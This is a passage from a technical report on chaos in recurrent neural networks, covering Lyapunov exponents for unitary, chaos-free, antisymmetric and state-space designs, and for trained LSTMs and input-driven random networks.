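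Real modReLU needs more care. Jing, Shen and colleagues (2016), in *Tunable Efficient Unitary Neural Networks (EUNN) and their application to RNNs*, write it as

modReLU(x) = sign(x) ReLU(|x| + b).

In a real-valued network, each unit's value lies on a line, so there is no sideways direction, and the activation's slope is 0 or 1 wherever it exists, even for a positive bias. Therefore λ is at most 0 for every orbit where it is defined. With the same weights, biases and state, the fixed point (2.5, 2.5) from the earlier example has λ = 0 in a real-valued network and λ = 1.27 in a complex-valued one.

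A positive bias instead creates a jump at zero. With b = 0.5, inputs of 0.001 and −0.001 become 0.501 and −0.501. Two states on opposite sides of zero can end up a unit apart after one step, however close they were before. The exponent doesn't include this separation, because it is an average of derivatives and the function has no derivative at the jump.

Some mathematical results limit how closely such jumps can make an orthogonal network's behavior resemble chaos. While all units stay on and the input is zero, the network is a piecewise isometry, which *Invariant measures for interval translations and some other piecewise continuous maps* (2018) describes as a map that splits the space into finitely many parts and moves each without changing distances inside it. Topological entropy measures how fast the number of distinguishable orbits grows with time, and a positive value is another common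 sign of chaos. Jérôme Buzzi proved that piecewise isometries on a finite union of polytopes (shapes with flat sides) have zero topological entropy.

Buzzi's theorem no longer applies once units switch off, because distances then shrink. In *A piece-wise affine contracting map with positive entropy*, Kruglikov and Rypdal construct a two-dimensional map with jumps that contracts within each piece but has positive topological entropy. Their map isn't an orthogonal network, but it shows why λ ≤ 0 can't rule out chaos when a map has jumps. A later section discusses this limit of the test.

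### What changes in closed loop

None of these guarantees covers a closed-loop run, because closing the loop changes the matrix that acts on the state, as it does in a reservoir computer. When W is real, the matrix acting on the real part of the state becomes W + V W_out, where W_out is the output matrix. This matrix is generally not orthogonal, and its norm can be far above 1.

The two-unit ReLU network from the section on plain networks gives an exact example. Let W be the identity matrix, which is unitary, let V be the identity as well, and choose

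```
W_out = | 1  −4 |      b = |   0  |
        | 2  −5 |          | −1/2 |
```

where the output depends only on the real part of the state. With the loop closed, real states pass through the matrix with rows (2, −4) and (2, −4). On the relevant orbits, modReLU with these biases does exactly what ReLU did before, and the network follows the same tent map, with λ = ln 2. No bias is positive, so the unitary network can't be chaotic when it runs on outside input, but it is chaotic when it runs on its own output.

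Unitary networks can be chaotic in closed loop, but that doesn't make them good at imitating chaotic systems. In *Backpropagation Algorithms and Reservoir Computing in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Vlachas, Pathak and colleagues (2019) tested them on Lorenz-96, a simplified model of the atmosphere with 40 variables arranged in a ring. They trained networks to predict the next state, then ran them in closed loop from 100 starting points. They measured how long, in Lyapunov times of the true system, the average forecast's error stayed within half a standard deviation.

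| Strength of forcing | Data given to the network | Best unitary network, in Lyapunov times |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 35 main components | 0.43 |
| 8 | All 40 components | 0.58 |
| 10 | 35 main components | 0.49 |
| 10 | All 40 components | 0.63 |

The unitary networks' best scores were the lowest of the four designs that Vlachas and colleagues compared. Their forecasts also drifted away from the attractor in almost every case, so the researchers left them out of the comparison of long-run statistics. They then divided the ring among 20 small networks, each of which predicted two variables using its neighbours' values. Every unitary version they trained became unstable within a few steps.

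Runaway forecasts suggest too much expansion in closed loop, whereas we would expect too little if the unitary matrix were suppressing chaos. Vlachas and colleagues suspect that the problem was the difficulty of finding good training settings rather than a limit on what unitary networks can represent. They did not report Lyapunov exponents for these networks, so we don't know whether any of them was chaotic before it drifted away.

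## Which other designs rule chaos out, and what do they give up?

Several other designs rule chaos out, but usually only for some kinds of run. They make the old state fade, or let it rotate without growing. This has reduced performance only slightly on language and memory tasks. But a network that can't be chaotic when it runs on its own output can't imitate a chaotic system for long.

### The Chaos-Free Network

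Laurent and von Brecht proposed the Chaos-Free Network (CFN) in 2016, alongside their examples of chaos in LSTMs and GRUs. Its state h_t follows

```
h_t = θ_t tanh(h_{t−1}) + η_t tanh(W s_t)
θ_t = σ(U_θ h_{t−1} + V_θ s_t + b_θ)      forget gate
η_t = σ(U_η h_{t−1} + V_η s_t + b_η)      input gate
```

where s_t is the input and the rest of the notation is the same as for the LSTM. Unlike an LSTM, the CFN computes new content from the current input alone, so one unit can affect another only through the gates.

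With zero input, every orbit tends to zero. The proof is short:

1. The second term disappears, because tanh(0) = 0. The rule becomes h_t = θ_t tanh(h_{t−1}).
2. After one step, every component of the state lies between −1 and 1, so the number entering each forget gate stays below some constant C. No gate then exceeds σ(C), which is below 1.
3. Since |tanh(x)| is never larger than |x|, each component shrinks at every step to at most σ(C) times its previous size.

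The step Jacobian at zero is diagonal with entries σ(b_θ), so the exponent λ is the logarithm of the largest entry. Laurent and von Brecht started training with b_θ = 1, which gives a forget gate of 0.73 and a λ of about −0.31.

The table compares the perplexity of the CFN with that of LSTMs that had the same number of parameters. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next word, so lower is better. The Text8 figures are for the development set, and the others are for the test set. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

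| Text and network size | LSTM | CFN |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank, 5 million parameters | 105.1 | 106.3 |
| Penn Treebank, 20 million, with dropout | 74.3 | 74.9 |
| Penn Treebank, 50 million, with dropout | 71.8 | 72.2 |
| Text8, 46.4 million | 139.9 | 142.0 |

The LSTM did better every time, but never by more than about 1.5%. Laurent and von Brecht concluded that an LSTM's capacity for chaos can't explain its success at predicting words. They left open whether the CFN would do as well on tasks that need longer memory. Extra layers may help it remember for longer. When they fed 1,000 words to a trained two-layer CFN and then switched the input off, the first layer kept information for about 10 to 20 steps and the second for about 100.

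### Constant input can make the CFN chaotic

The name "Chaos-Free Network" is too broad, because the proof covers only zero input. The following counterexample comes from a calculation made for this report, not from a published source.

Suppose the input is the same at every step, as when a text repeats one word, and suppose it holds every forget gate very close to 0. The old state then survives only inside the input gate. The new-content term tanh(W s_t) is constant and only rescales the state, so the weights can compensate for it. What remains is an ordinary sigmoid network,

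h' = σ(Uh + c),

where c combines the bias with the constant input. Two units are enough for chaotic orbits. Let both rows of U be (20, −20), let c = (−5, −9), and write x = 20(h_1 − h_2). Then

x' = 20[σ(x − 5) − σ(x − 9)].

As x goes from 3 to 6, x' rises from about 2.3 to 13.7, and as x goes from 8 to 11, it falls back to 2.3. One step therefore stretches each interval across both. As in the unitary example, for any sequence of visits to the two intervals, even one set by coin tosses, some starting state follows it. Each step along such an orbit multiplies a small gap in x by at least 2.5, so λ is above 0.9. Setting the forget gate to one millionth instead of exactly 0 changes these numbers far too little to affect the conclusion.

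Almost every other starting state of this small network leads to a stable fixed point near x = 0.15, so its chaotic orbits are exceptional. In larger networks, typical orbits can be chaotic. Substituting h = (1 + z)/2 turns any tanh network z' = tanh(Jz) into a sigmoid network with weight matrix 4J and a suitable bias, because σ(x) = (1 + tanh(x/2))/2. Large random tanh networks are chaotic above a coupling strength of 1, so the matching sigmoid networks are chaotic above 4. *Topological Origin of the Diversity of Timescales in Recurrent Neural Circuits* (2026) maps this kind of transition numerically in a fully connected network and finds that making the weights more symmetric suppresses chaos.

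Laurent and von Brecht also prove a bound for runs with input, but it limits the size of each component of the state, not how far apart the states of two copies of the network can get.

### Damping that outweighs the weights

A contraction condition gives a stronger guarantee. It makes any two copies of a network that receive the same input approach each other, whatever that input is. For a plain network, a small enough weight norm does this. Erichson, Azencot and colleagues (2020), in *Lipschitz Recurrent Neural Networks*, give a less restrictive version for a network in continuous time:

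dh/dt = Ah + tanh(Wh + Us + b).

Let a be the slowest rate at which the symmetric part of A, (A + Aᵀ)/2, shrinks a vector. The condition is

a > ‖W‖.

Erichson and colleagues use tools from control theory to prove that an equilibrium is then globally stable. The first term shrinks the gap between two copies at a rate of at least a, while the second can stretch it at a rate of at most ‖W‖, because the slope of tanh never exceeds 1. λ is therefore at most ‖W‖ − a per unit of time. If a is 2 and ‖W‖ is 1, any gap falls to 37% of its size or less in each unit of time. A computer must simulate the equation in steps short enough to preserve the contraction.

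Training can break the condition. Erichson and colleagues build the matrices A and W from a symmetric part, an antisymmetric part and a multiple of the identity matrix. They show that when the antisymmetric part dominates, the eigenvalues that matter for stability change slowly during training, but they can't guarantee that the network stays in the stable region.

This network rules out chaos only while the condition holds, though Mikhaeil and colleagues list it among the designs that can't produce chaos. If A is −I and W is a large random matrix, both of which the construction allows, the network is equivalent to the leaky random network from the section on plain networks and becomes chaotic once the weights are strong enough.

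### Antisymmetric weights

Contraction makes a network forget. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *AntisymmetricRNN*, wanted a stable network that forgets as little as possible, so they used a matrix K = W − Wᵀ, whose entries change sign when reflected across the diagonal. Such a matrix has purely imaginary eigenvalues, which describe rotation without growth or decay. Their update is

h_t = h_{t−1} + ε tanh((K − γI) h_{t−1} + V s_t + b),

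where ε is the step size and γ adds a little damping. They ask that every eigenvalue μ of the continuous-time Jacobian satisfy |1 + εμ| ≤ 1 at each step. Without damping this fails, because each straight step carries the state slightly outwards, as in the two-unit GRU.

Their argument relies on the Jacobian changing slowly. Well-behaved eigenvalues at each step don't guarantee that the product of Jacobians stays small, as the two alternating matrices in the section on computing λ showed. Erichson and colleagues therefore describe the result as a local guarantee.

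For constant input, including zero, we can do better with a short calculation. Let y = (K − γI)h + Vs + b, the vector that enters tanh, and define an energy

E = Σ ln cosh(y_i).

The antisymmetric part K leaves this energy unchanged, the damping lowers it, and the finite step size raises it. If ω is the largest rotation rate among the eigenvalues of K, the damping wins whenever

ε(γ² + ω²) < 2γ.

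The energy then falls to zero and every orbit converges to the same fixed point, so chaos is impossible. Chang and colleagues illustrate their design with ε = 0.1, ω = 2 and γ = 0.15, which narrowly fails to meet this condition. Small states grow by about 0.5% per step, and γ would have to be slightly above 0.2 to prevent this growth.

The calculation doesn't cover networks with changing input, which can add energy at every step, or networks without damping. In *Generative System Dynamics in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Casoni, Guidi and colleagues (2025) study undamped networks in continuous time with zero input, because they want networks that oscillate forever. They prove that the state of a two-unit network follows a closed curve, along which an energy like E stays constant, and they extend the conservation result to networks made of separate pairs. Each pair traces its own closed curve,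 so nearby states separate at most linearly and λ is 0.

The energy is constant for any antisymmetric matrix, but in networks of four or more units that doesn't by itself rule out chaos. A frictionless double pendulum also conserves energy, yet is a standard example of a chaotic system. Undamped antisymmetric networks also preserve volume in continuous time, so their Lyapunov exponents add up to zero, which means that either all of them are zero or the largest, λ, is positive.

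### Networks of oscillators

A related design treats each unit as a damped spring. Suppose the acceleration of the units is

tanh(Wy + Vs + b) − ky − cv,

where y is their position, v their velocity, k the stiffness of the springs and c the friction. Mikhaeil and colleagues write that networks based on coupled oscillators can't be chaotic, because the underlying equations don't let nearby orbits separate exponentially.

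This must also depend on the weights. Copies with the same input merge if ‖W‖ < k and c² ≥ 2k, by a standard argument from control theory. But with large weights and heavy friction, the positions follow almost the same equation as a leaky random network, which can be chaotic. Even a single spring can be chaotic if its stiffness changes as it stretches. Mikhaeil and colleagues use such a system, the Duffing oscillator with a regular external push, as one of their chaotic test cases.

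### State-space layers

A state-space layer avoids these difficulties by making the recurrence linear. The best-known example is Mamba, introduced in 2023 as an alternative to the transformer, the design behind most large language models. Leaving out the output, one step of a Mamba layer is

x_t = exp(Δ_t A) x_{t−1} + B_t s_t.

A and Δ_t are diagonal matrices, so each component of the state is multiplied by its own factor. Δ_t and B_t depend on the input but not on the layer's previous state. No entry of A is positive and no entry of Δ_t is negative, so every factor lies between 0 and 1.

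*Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* (Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon, 2024) uses this to prove that λ ≤ 0. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so each component contributes an exponent of A_i times its average Δ_i, and λ is the largest of these. For example, A_i = −1 and an average Δ_i of 0.1 give an exponent of −0.1. Unlike the condition on the Lipschitz network, the condition on A still holds after training, because the software stores A in a form that can't become positive.

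To test whether rounding errors build up when Mamba runs at lower numerical precision, Halloran and colleagues compared its accuracy on a multiple-choice exam at full precision and in two 16-bit formats. Mamba's accuracy changed by an average of 0.10 percentage points in one format and 0.48 in the other. The changes for Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same text, were 0.13 and 0.41.

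The proof treats the inputs as given, so it covers driven runs. Stacking layers doesn't change the conclusion, because information flows only upwards and the exponents of the whole stack are those of its layers. Feeding the output back is different. Take a layer with a single state x and a constant factor of 0.5, and let a small output network compute 3.5x − 4x². If this output becomes the next input, then

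x' = 0.5x + 3.5x − 4x² = 4x(1 − x),

which is the logistic map, with λ = ln 2 for typical orbits. The recurrence factor never rises above 0.5, and the closed-loop run is still chaotic.

### The price of stability

Stable designs have given up surprisingly little performance when run with input. The CFN nearly matched the LSTM on text. Chang and colleagues report that their much simpler network beat LSTMs on tasks that require long memory and matched them where short-term dependencies dominate. Erichson and colleagues found that theirs could outperform existing recurrent designs on image, language and speech tasks.

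Mamba has a clear weakness, which comes from having only positive factors, not from its lack of chaos. A network that reads zeros and ones can easily track whether the number of ones so far is odd by multiplying its state by −1 at every 1 and by 1 at every 0. Mamba can't use this method because it has no negative factors. Earlier work proved that at finite precision no diagonal state-space model with only positive factors can count in cycles of any length.

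Karuvally, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expressivity and Scalability with Adaptive Unitary SSMs*, remove this limit without making the layer unstable. They multiply the state by complex factors of size exactly 1, whose angles depend on the input. For example, a layer that turns its state by a third of a circle at every 1 counts the 1s modulo 3, and other angles let it count in cycles of any length. In a driven run λ is exactly 0, so the layer is no more chaotic than Mamba.

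They also prove that alternating these layers with Mamba layers gives a network that can recognise every "solvable" regular language. These languages form a large class of patterns that a machine with finitely many states can check. The proof allows numerical precision to grow slowly with input length. In tests, the new layers and the combined network did better than earlier state-space models on tasks such as modular arithmetic and telling whether a count is odd or even.

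The drawback of a λ of 0 is that a state that only rotates preserves errors along with the count. Mamba's state fades, which gradually erases errors. This may be one reason to combine the two kinds of layer.

Ruling out chaos limits a network much more when it has to generate a chaotic signal by itself. Mikhaeil and colleagues argue that a network fits chaotic data very poorly if all its Lyapunov exponents are forced to be zero or negative. Their tanh networks and LSTMs, which had no such constraint, learned to reproduce the Lorenz attractor.

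That argument applies in full only if the guarantee covers the closed-loop run. A model cannot faithfully imitate the Lorenz system if it meets a contraction condition that includes the feedback path. Mamba's guarantee doesn't cover that path, as the logistic example shows. A forecasting model can therefore use a recurrence that is stable while real data drive it and still produce chaos when it runs on its own predictions, much as a reservoir computer does.

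## Are trained networks chaotic when they run, and does input suppress it?

Networks trained on text appear to be stable while real text drives them. With the input switched off, one trained LSTM behaved chaotically and another settled to a fixed point, so the answer depends on the network. In random networks, strong and varied input usually lowers λ if it reaches enough units.

### Two studies of networks trained on text

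The best-known evidence for chaos in a trained network comes from an LSTM that Laurent and von Brecht described in 2016. It had one layer of 228 units and 5 million parameters, and was trained on 929,000 words of the Penn Treebank. With zero input, its nearby orbits diverged. Laurent and von Brecht plotted one hidden unit for two orbits over 1,600 of these zero-input steps, and neither orbit settled into a visible pattern. When the network received real text, distant orbits merged after about 70 words.

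The 70 words give a rough estimate of λ. If two curves look merged once the gap between them has shrunk to about 1% of its original size, the gap's average exponential rate of change is ln(0.01)/70, or about −0.07 per word.

Vakilipourtakalou and Mou (2020), in *How Chaotic Are Recurrent Neural Networks?*, reached the opposite conclusion about trained networks. They trained a plain network and an LSTM, each with 300 hidden units, on Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina* (about 400,000 words). Each network then generated text, with the most probable word at each step becoming the next input. They started a run from every word in the vocabulary, about 15,000 runs in each setting. After 2,000 to 20,000 steps, they looked for a repeating sequence of words and used another 2,000 to 40,000 steps to confirm it.

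Every run ended in a repeating sequence. The table gives its average length in words.

| Network | Before training | Epoch 10 | Epoch 20 | Epoch 30 | Epoch 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4 | 39 | 234 | 182 | 101 |
| LSTM | 3 | 27 | 2,408 | 3,713 | 4,018 |

With zero input and random starting states, every run of both networks ended up repeating the same word forever, and the states that Vakilipourtakalou and Mou plotted approached a single point.

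They concluded that recurrent networks can be chaotic with certain weights, but not in realistic use, whether the weights are random or well trained. They reproduced chaos from earlier work with its authors' help, but described the earlier examples as mostly small networks with hand-chosen weights. That description fits the two-unit LSTM better than the 228-unit one, whose weights came from ordinary training.

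### Where the two results really conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing different kinds of run. Vakilipourtakalou and Mou describe their text-generation test as "with input", but it is a closed-loop run because the network receives no text from outside.

| Kind of run | Laurent and von Brecht | Vakilipourtakalou and Mou |
|---|---|---|
| Zero input | Nearby states separate | States approach a fixed point |
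| Driven by real text | Distant states merge | Not tested |
| Closed loop, likeliest word | Not tested | Words repeat |

We would expect repeating words from a network whose states merge while it reads. Suppose that after the network has read 70 words, its starting state no longer affects which word it rates most likely. The last 70 words then determine the next one. Because the vocabulary is finite, there are only finitely many strings of 70 words, so one must eventually recur, and the text repeats from then on. This argument doesn't explain why the cycles were as short as a few thousand words, but it means that a network could repeat itself in closed loop and still be chaotic with zero input.

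The repetition also depends on always picking the most likely word. Text generators often draw each word at random from the predicted probabilities instead, which can prevent a cycle whether or not the network is chaotic.

Ribeiro, Tiels and colleagues (2019) point out in *Beyond exploding and vanishing gradients* that a network can have different attractors when it reads its own predictions than when it reads the true previous words, as in training.

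That leaves the zero-input runs, where the two studies do conflict. Neither provides enough evidence to say what trained networks usually do.

The first problem is that Vakilipourtakalou and Mou looked for repetition in the output words, which they acknowledge only approximates repetition in the state. If the state repeats, the words must repeat, but the reverse need not hold. The state could vary irregularly within a region where the same word is always most likely. They checked by plotting some of the states in two dimensions, and the plots support their reading. But the closed-loop orbits in those plots had cycles of only 3 to 26 words, so they don't confirm that the state repeats in the cycles of several thousand words.

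Laurent and von Brecht looked at the state directly, but they show only one pair of orbits for the trained network, over 1,600 steps. An orbit can look irregular for that long and still settle down later.

The networks were also trained differently. Laurent and von Brecht used update steps of a fixed length, which they cut to a third after every epoch. Vakilipourtakalou and Mou used Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. The training texts and network sizes differed too. These differences could matter because chaos can depend on the overall scale of the weights. When Ribeiro and colleagues multiplied all the weights of a two-unit LSTM by a common factor, they saw chaos only for factors between about 0.9 and 1.45. The 2025 LSTM experiments suggest that when training stopped could matter too.

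Neither paper reports training the same design several times. The 15,000 runs in each setting cover many starting states but share one set of weights, so they can't show how often training produces a chaotic network.

Neither study computed λ. Computing it for the 228-unit LSTM would mean tracking all 456 components of the state over a long run, after a warm-up. A clearly positive value would be better evidence of chaos than two diverging curves, and would also give the doubling time. For a network at a fixed point, λ depends on a single Jacobian, so it is quick to compute, and it would show whether the network is strongly stable or close to instability. Repeating both calculations for many trained networks would show how common chaos is.

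λ would be less informative in the closed-loop runs. A tiny change in the state normally leaves the most likely word unchanged, so the feedback contributes nothing to the Jacobian, and the exponent is the same as if the generated text had been supplied from outside. A positive value would show that the states are irregular even when the words repeat. But with a negative value, the two copies could still diverge when two words are almost equally likely, because a tiny difference in the state would then change the next input.

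### What λ means when the input keeps changing

For a driven network, λ compares two copies that receive the same input. Takasu and Aoyagi (2024), in *Suppression of chaos in a partially driven recurrent neural network*, write the exponent as

λ = lim_{T→∞} (1/T) ln(‖δ_T‖ / ‖δ_0‖),

where δ_t is the gap between the copies at step t, and the starting gap is again vanishingly small. Many papers call this the conditional Lyapunov exponent, because it depends on the input.

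The definition is simple, but the theory behind it needs some care. Oseledets' theorem and the definition of an attractor both assume that the same update rule applies at every step, which isn't true of a driven network. As mentioned earlier, Mikhaeil and colleagues deal with this by adding time to the state. If x_{t+1} = F(x_t, t), they define z_t = (x_t, t) and

G(z_t) = (F(x_t, t), t + 1).

The rule G never changes, so the enlarged system is formally undriven.

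The rewriting is correct, but the enlarged system lacks most of the properties the theory assumes. Because time keeps increasing, the system has no fixed points, periodic orbits or bounded orbits. It therefore can't have a bounded attractor or an invariant probability distribution, which Oseledets' theorem requires. Theorems about networks that converge to a fixed point or have a chaotic attractor don't apply to it.

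Time also adds a Lyapunov exponent of its own. Take the one-unit linear network x_t = 0.5x_{t−1} + s_t. Two copies with the same input halve their gap at each step, so λ = ln 0.5, or about −0.69. With time as a coordinate, the step Jacobian becomes

```
| 0.5   a_t |
|  0     1  |
```

where a_t is the rate at which the input changes with time. The 1 means that a small shift in time never shrinks. As long as a_t is bounded, the largest exponent of the enlarged system is 0, even though the copies merge. In general it can never be negative, so the sign test can no longer recognise a stable network. (Inputs arrive only at whole steps, so a_t doesn't even exist unless one invents values in between.)

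Some of Mikhaeil and colleagues' results avoid these problems. Their formula for λ uses only the derivatives of the network's own state, so it gives the conditional exponent. Bounds on the norm of each Jacobian, such as the one for plain networks, also hold for any input.

A better choice of extra coordinate depends on the input. If the input repeats every 12 steps, the position in the cycle is enough, and it stays bounded. If another dynamical system generates the input, one can add that system's state. But then the joint system may have a positive exponent only because the source is chaotic, as when a stable network reads data from the Lorenz system. So the test has to use only the gaps between the network's own states.

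For random input, the extra coordinate can be the entire input sequence, past and future. Each step shifts the sequence by one place. If the input is stationary, meaning its statistics don't change over time, this shift leaves the probabilities of sequences unchanged. A bounded network with a continuous update rule then has an invariant distribution over pairs of states and input sequences, and Oseledets' theorem applies to the network's own Jacobians, with no extra zero exponent. Engelken and colleagues and *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs* both use this approach, which comes from the theory of random dynamical systems. If the invariant distribution is also ergodic, nearly every input sequence gives the same λ.

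The attractor now moves with the input. When λ is negative, nearby copies converge to the same moving state, called a random sink. According to *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs*, the theory should cover written text and motion-capture data as well as the uncorrelated noise assumed in most mathematical results, as long as correlations in the data don't last forever.

A negative λ does not guarantee that all copies merge because, as Takasu and Aoyagi point out, a network may have two stable responses to the same input. Consider the one-unit network z_t = tanh(2z_{t−1} + s_t), with every input between −0.1 and 0.1. A copy that starts at 0.9 stays above 0.9, and one that starts at −0.9 stays below −0.9. Each step shrinks a small gap to about a quarter of its size or less, so λ is below −1.3, but the two copies never meet. In their driven test, Laurent and von Brecht started the two orbits far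 apart, so their result is evidence of a common response and not only of local stability. In Takasu and Aoyagi's simulations, the copies always merged when λ was negative.

### How input lowers λ

Engelken and colleagues found in 2020 that λ in random tanh networks fell steadily as they strengthened the noise driving each unit. The entropy rate and the attractor's dimension also fell. With strong enough noise, the entropy rate reached zero, and any complexity left in the activity came from the input.

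They describe two reasons for this:

- **Saturation.** Strong input saturates more units, which then pass on little of any difference between two copies.
- **Loss of correlation.** Without input, successive Jacobians resemble one another, so a gap can keep growing in similar directions for several steps. Noise makes the Jacobians change faster and interrupts this growth.

A formula from Takasu and Aoyagi gives the input strength needed to suppress chaos in a leak-free network whose activation function is close to tanh in shape. At a coupling strength of g = 3, λ is about 0.33 without input. If each unit has its own fixed input weight, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and a common signal flips at random between s and −s, then according to the formula λ becomes negative once s exceeds about 4.2. At that threshold, a unit's external input is typically about one and a half times as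 large as its input from the other units.

Later work finds the same tendency. *Dynamics of random recurrent neural networks* (2026) notes that with noise, chaos starts at stronger coupling. Constant input can also suppress chaos. *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings* (2026) divides a network's activity into a steady response to the input and chaotic fluctuations around it. At g = 3, stronger input increased the steady response and reduced the fluctuations, which vanished at a critical input strength.

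There is less evidence for LSTMs. Engelken and colleagues simulated random LSTMs with 200 units and a coupling strength of 3 in each of the four weight matrices, and found that they were chaotic with zero input. Raising the forget-gate bias lowered λ but increased the dimension of the attractor, because more exponents gathered near zero. They also report that driving each unit with independent noise lowered both the entropy rate and the dimension, as in plain networks, but they don't give the numbers.

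Input doesn't always make a network more stable. As earlier sections described, a Chaos-Free Network becomes chaotic when its input is constant, and a constant random input can make gated networks near the transition chaotic. Input stabilises a network when it saturates units, moving them to flatter parts of their activation functions, but it can destabilise a network by moving units to steeper parts or opening closed gates.

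### When too few units receive the input

If only some units receive input, making it stronger may not be enough. Takasu and Aoyagi studied this case by driving a fraction p of the units in a large random network. Very strong input saturates the driven units completely, so they pass on no differences at all. But the other units can still pass differences among themselves. In a fully connected network, the exponent then approaches

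λ = ½ ln(g²(1 − p) / √(1 + πK)),

where K is the variance of the input that a unit receives from the rest of the network. The factor 1 − p is the share of units that can still transmit a difference. The square root reflects how far the undriven units are saturated by the activity of the network itself.

Solving these equations for g = 3 gives the following values.

| Share of units driven | λ with very strong input |
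|---|---|
| None | 0.33 |
| 40% | 0.04 |
| 44% | 0 |
| 60% | −0.18 |

At 40%, even unlimited input leaves the network chaotic, although it increases the time a small gap between trajectories takes to double from two steps to about 18. Takasu and Aoyagi's simulations of 1,000 units agree with the theory. At 60%, λ became negative only when the noise had a standard deviation of about 20.

The critical share depends only on how chaotic the network is without input. At g = 1.5, where λ without input is about 0.07, driving 7.4% of the units is enough to suppress the chaos. Removing connections at random lowers both λ and the critical share without changing the relation between them.

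The theory assumes that K settles to a constant as the input grows. This assumption fails if the input is often exactly zero, since amplifying zero has no effect. Conversely, someone who knows the network's dynamics could choose inputs that stabilise it even below the critical share. Engineers call this chaos control, but ordinary data are unlikely to stabilise the network this way.

These results are useful in reservoir computing. Takasu and Aoyagi tested how well a 1,000-unit network with g = 1.5 could reproduce its past inputs. With 15% or 50% of the units driven, they could bring λ to zero by adjusting the input strength, and memory was best near that point. With 5% or 7% driven, the network stayed chaotic and its memory stayed relatively poor.

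In an ordinary LSTM, the input weights can connect the input to every unit, so the input is less likely to reach too few units to suppress chaos. Training adjusts these weights, and the strength of the input depends on them, so training can change how strongly the data suppress chaos. It can also change how chaotic the network is without input.

### What exponents show in trained networks

*On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs* (2022) has the most direct measurements of trained, driven LSTMs. In one task, 60 LSTMs with different learning rates and amounts of dropout predicted the next character in *War and Peace*. Those whose largest exponent was negative but closer to zero predicted better, probably because differences fade more slowly in such a network, so it can use information from further back. Above about −0.5, higher exponents made little difference to prediction.

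In the other task, where LSTMs predicted human movements from motion-capture data, the average of all the exponents was a better guide to performance than the largest one. In the character task, the spectrum took on its general shape within the first few epochs, well before training ended.

These results suggest that LSTMs are stable when they read text, which agrees with Laurent and von Brecht's finding that orbits merge. But the values may be too low, because the calculation left out the exponents of the cell state. An exponent of −0.5 would shrink a difference to less than 1% of its original size in ten characters, which is a short memory for a good model of text. Memory that survives in the cell state could keep the true λ closer to zero. These 100-step estimates are also unreliable near zero.

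Vogt, Zheng and Shlizerman (2022), in *Lyapunov-Guided Representation of Recurrent Neural Network Performance*, tested whether Lyapunov exponents can be used to identify the more accurate networks. They trained 1,200 networks on each of two tasks and 1,600 on a third, which covered eight designs, including plain networks, LSTMs, GRUs and antisymmetric networks. They compared the largest exponent, the mean exponent, and a small neural network trained on the whole spectrum of exponents.

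| Task | Largest exponent | Mean exponent | Whole spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a signal made of four sine waves | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Predicting characters in *War and Peace* | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Recognising handwritten digits row by row | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.86 |

The numbers are F1 scores, which are high only when a method finds most of the accurate networks and includes few inaccurate ones. A perfect score is 1, and guessing scores about 0.5 when half the networks count as accurate. The largest exponent was therefore a good guide to accuracy for text, but it was barely better than guessing for digits and no better for the sine waves. Knowing that a network is stable is little help in predicting how well it does its task.

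Training can also remove chaos. Engelken and colleagues trained a chaotic random network of 200 units, with g = 1.5, to produce a sine wave. Afterwards its activity followed a closed curve and λ was zero, as expected for a steady oscillation in continuous time. The choice of training method can also affect stability on the same task. They used three methods to train networks of 500 units to respond to an input pulse with an oscillation of changing frequency. Full-FORCE, which adjusted every connection to match a teacher network, gave the most negative λ.

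The 228-unit LSTM probably changed in the opposite direction, since its weights before training were too small to destabilise the zero state. Jalan and colleagues (2026) describe a similar pattern in more recent LSTM experiments, in which the exponent rises through zero during training, but they illustrate it with a schematic figure rather than measured values. The experiments measured the final distance between two copies, averaged over many input sequences. To keep rounding errors from distorting the average, the researchers added e^−15, or about 3 × 10^−7, to every distance, so a logarithm of −15 meant the copies had merged.

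Most other recent measurements concern untrained networks. Xie and colleagues (2025), for instance, averaged λ over several random input sequences for their heavy-tailed networks, after discarding a warm-up period. The same procedure would work for trained language models, recurrent or not, but there is little data on how they behave while generating text. The November 2026 review *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* covers exponents that measure how differences grow from layer to layer, but notes that nobody has yet measured an exponent for text generation.

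## What does chaos do to training, and can a network still learn a chaotic system?

In a chaotic network, the gradient usually used for training grows exponentially with sequence length, because computing it multiplies the same step Jacobians that define λ. Networks can still learn chaotic systems if training keeps pulling their state back towards the data. The best reproduce the original system's largest exponent to within a few per cent. But a network can make good short-term forecasts and still have quite the wrong exponent.

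### Training multiplies the same Jacobians

Training adjusts each weight according to the gradient of the loss, which tells how fast the total error changes as that weight changes. The standard method for recurrent networks is backpropagation through time. A weight θ acts at every step, so the method adds up its effects from all earlier steps r on the error L_t at step t:

∂L_t/∂θ = Σ_r (∂L_t/∂z_t) (J_t J_{t−1} ··· J_{r+1}) (∂⁺z_r/∂θ).

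The last factor is the immediate effect of the weight on the state at step r. The Jacobians carry this effect forward to step t, and the first factor turns it into a change in the error. An effect from k steps ago therefore grows or shrinks by a factor of roughly e^{λk}. Over 100 steps, e^{λk} is about 22,000 if λ is 0.1 and about 0.00005 if λ is −0.1.

A huge gradient of this kind correctly measures the slope of the loss. Suppose we want to learn the coefficient a in x_t = a x_{t−1}(1 − x_{t−1}), and its value is just below 4. Small differences roughly double at each step, so changing a by one billionth can change the state completely after about 30 steps. The loss is then so jagged a function of a that its slope at one point is almost no help in finding the minimum.

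### Three theorems about gradients

Mikhaeil and colleagues prove how the gradient behaves in the long run for plain recurrent networks, LSTMs, GRUs and piecewise-linear recurrent networks (PLRNNs). A PLRNN updates its state by z_t = Az_{t−1} + W ReLU(z_{t−1}) + h, where A is diagonal, so each unit has its own decay factor.

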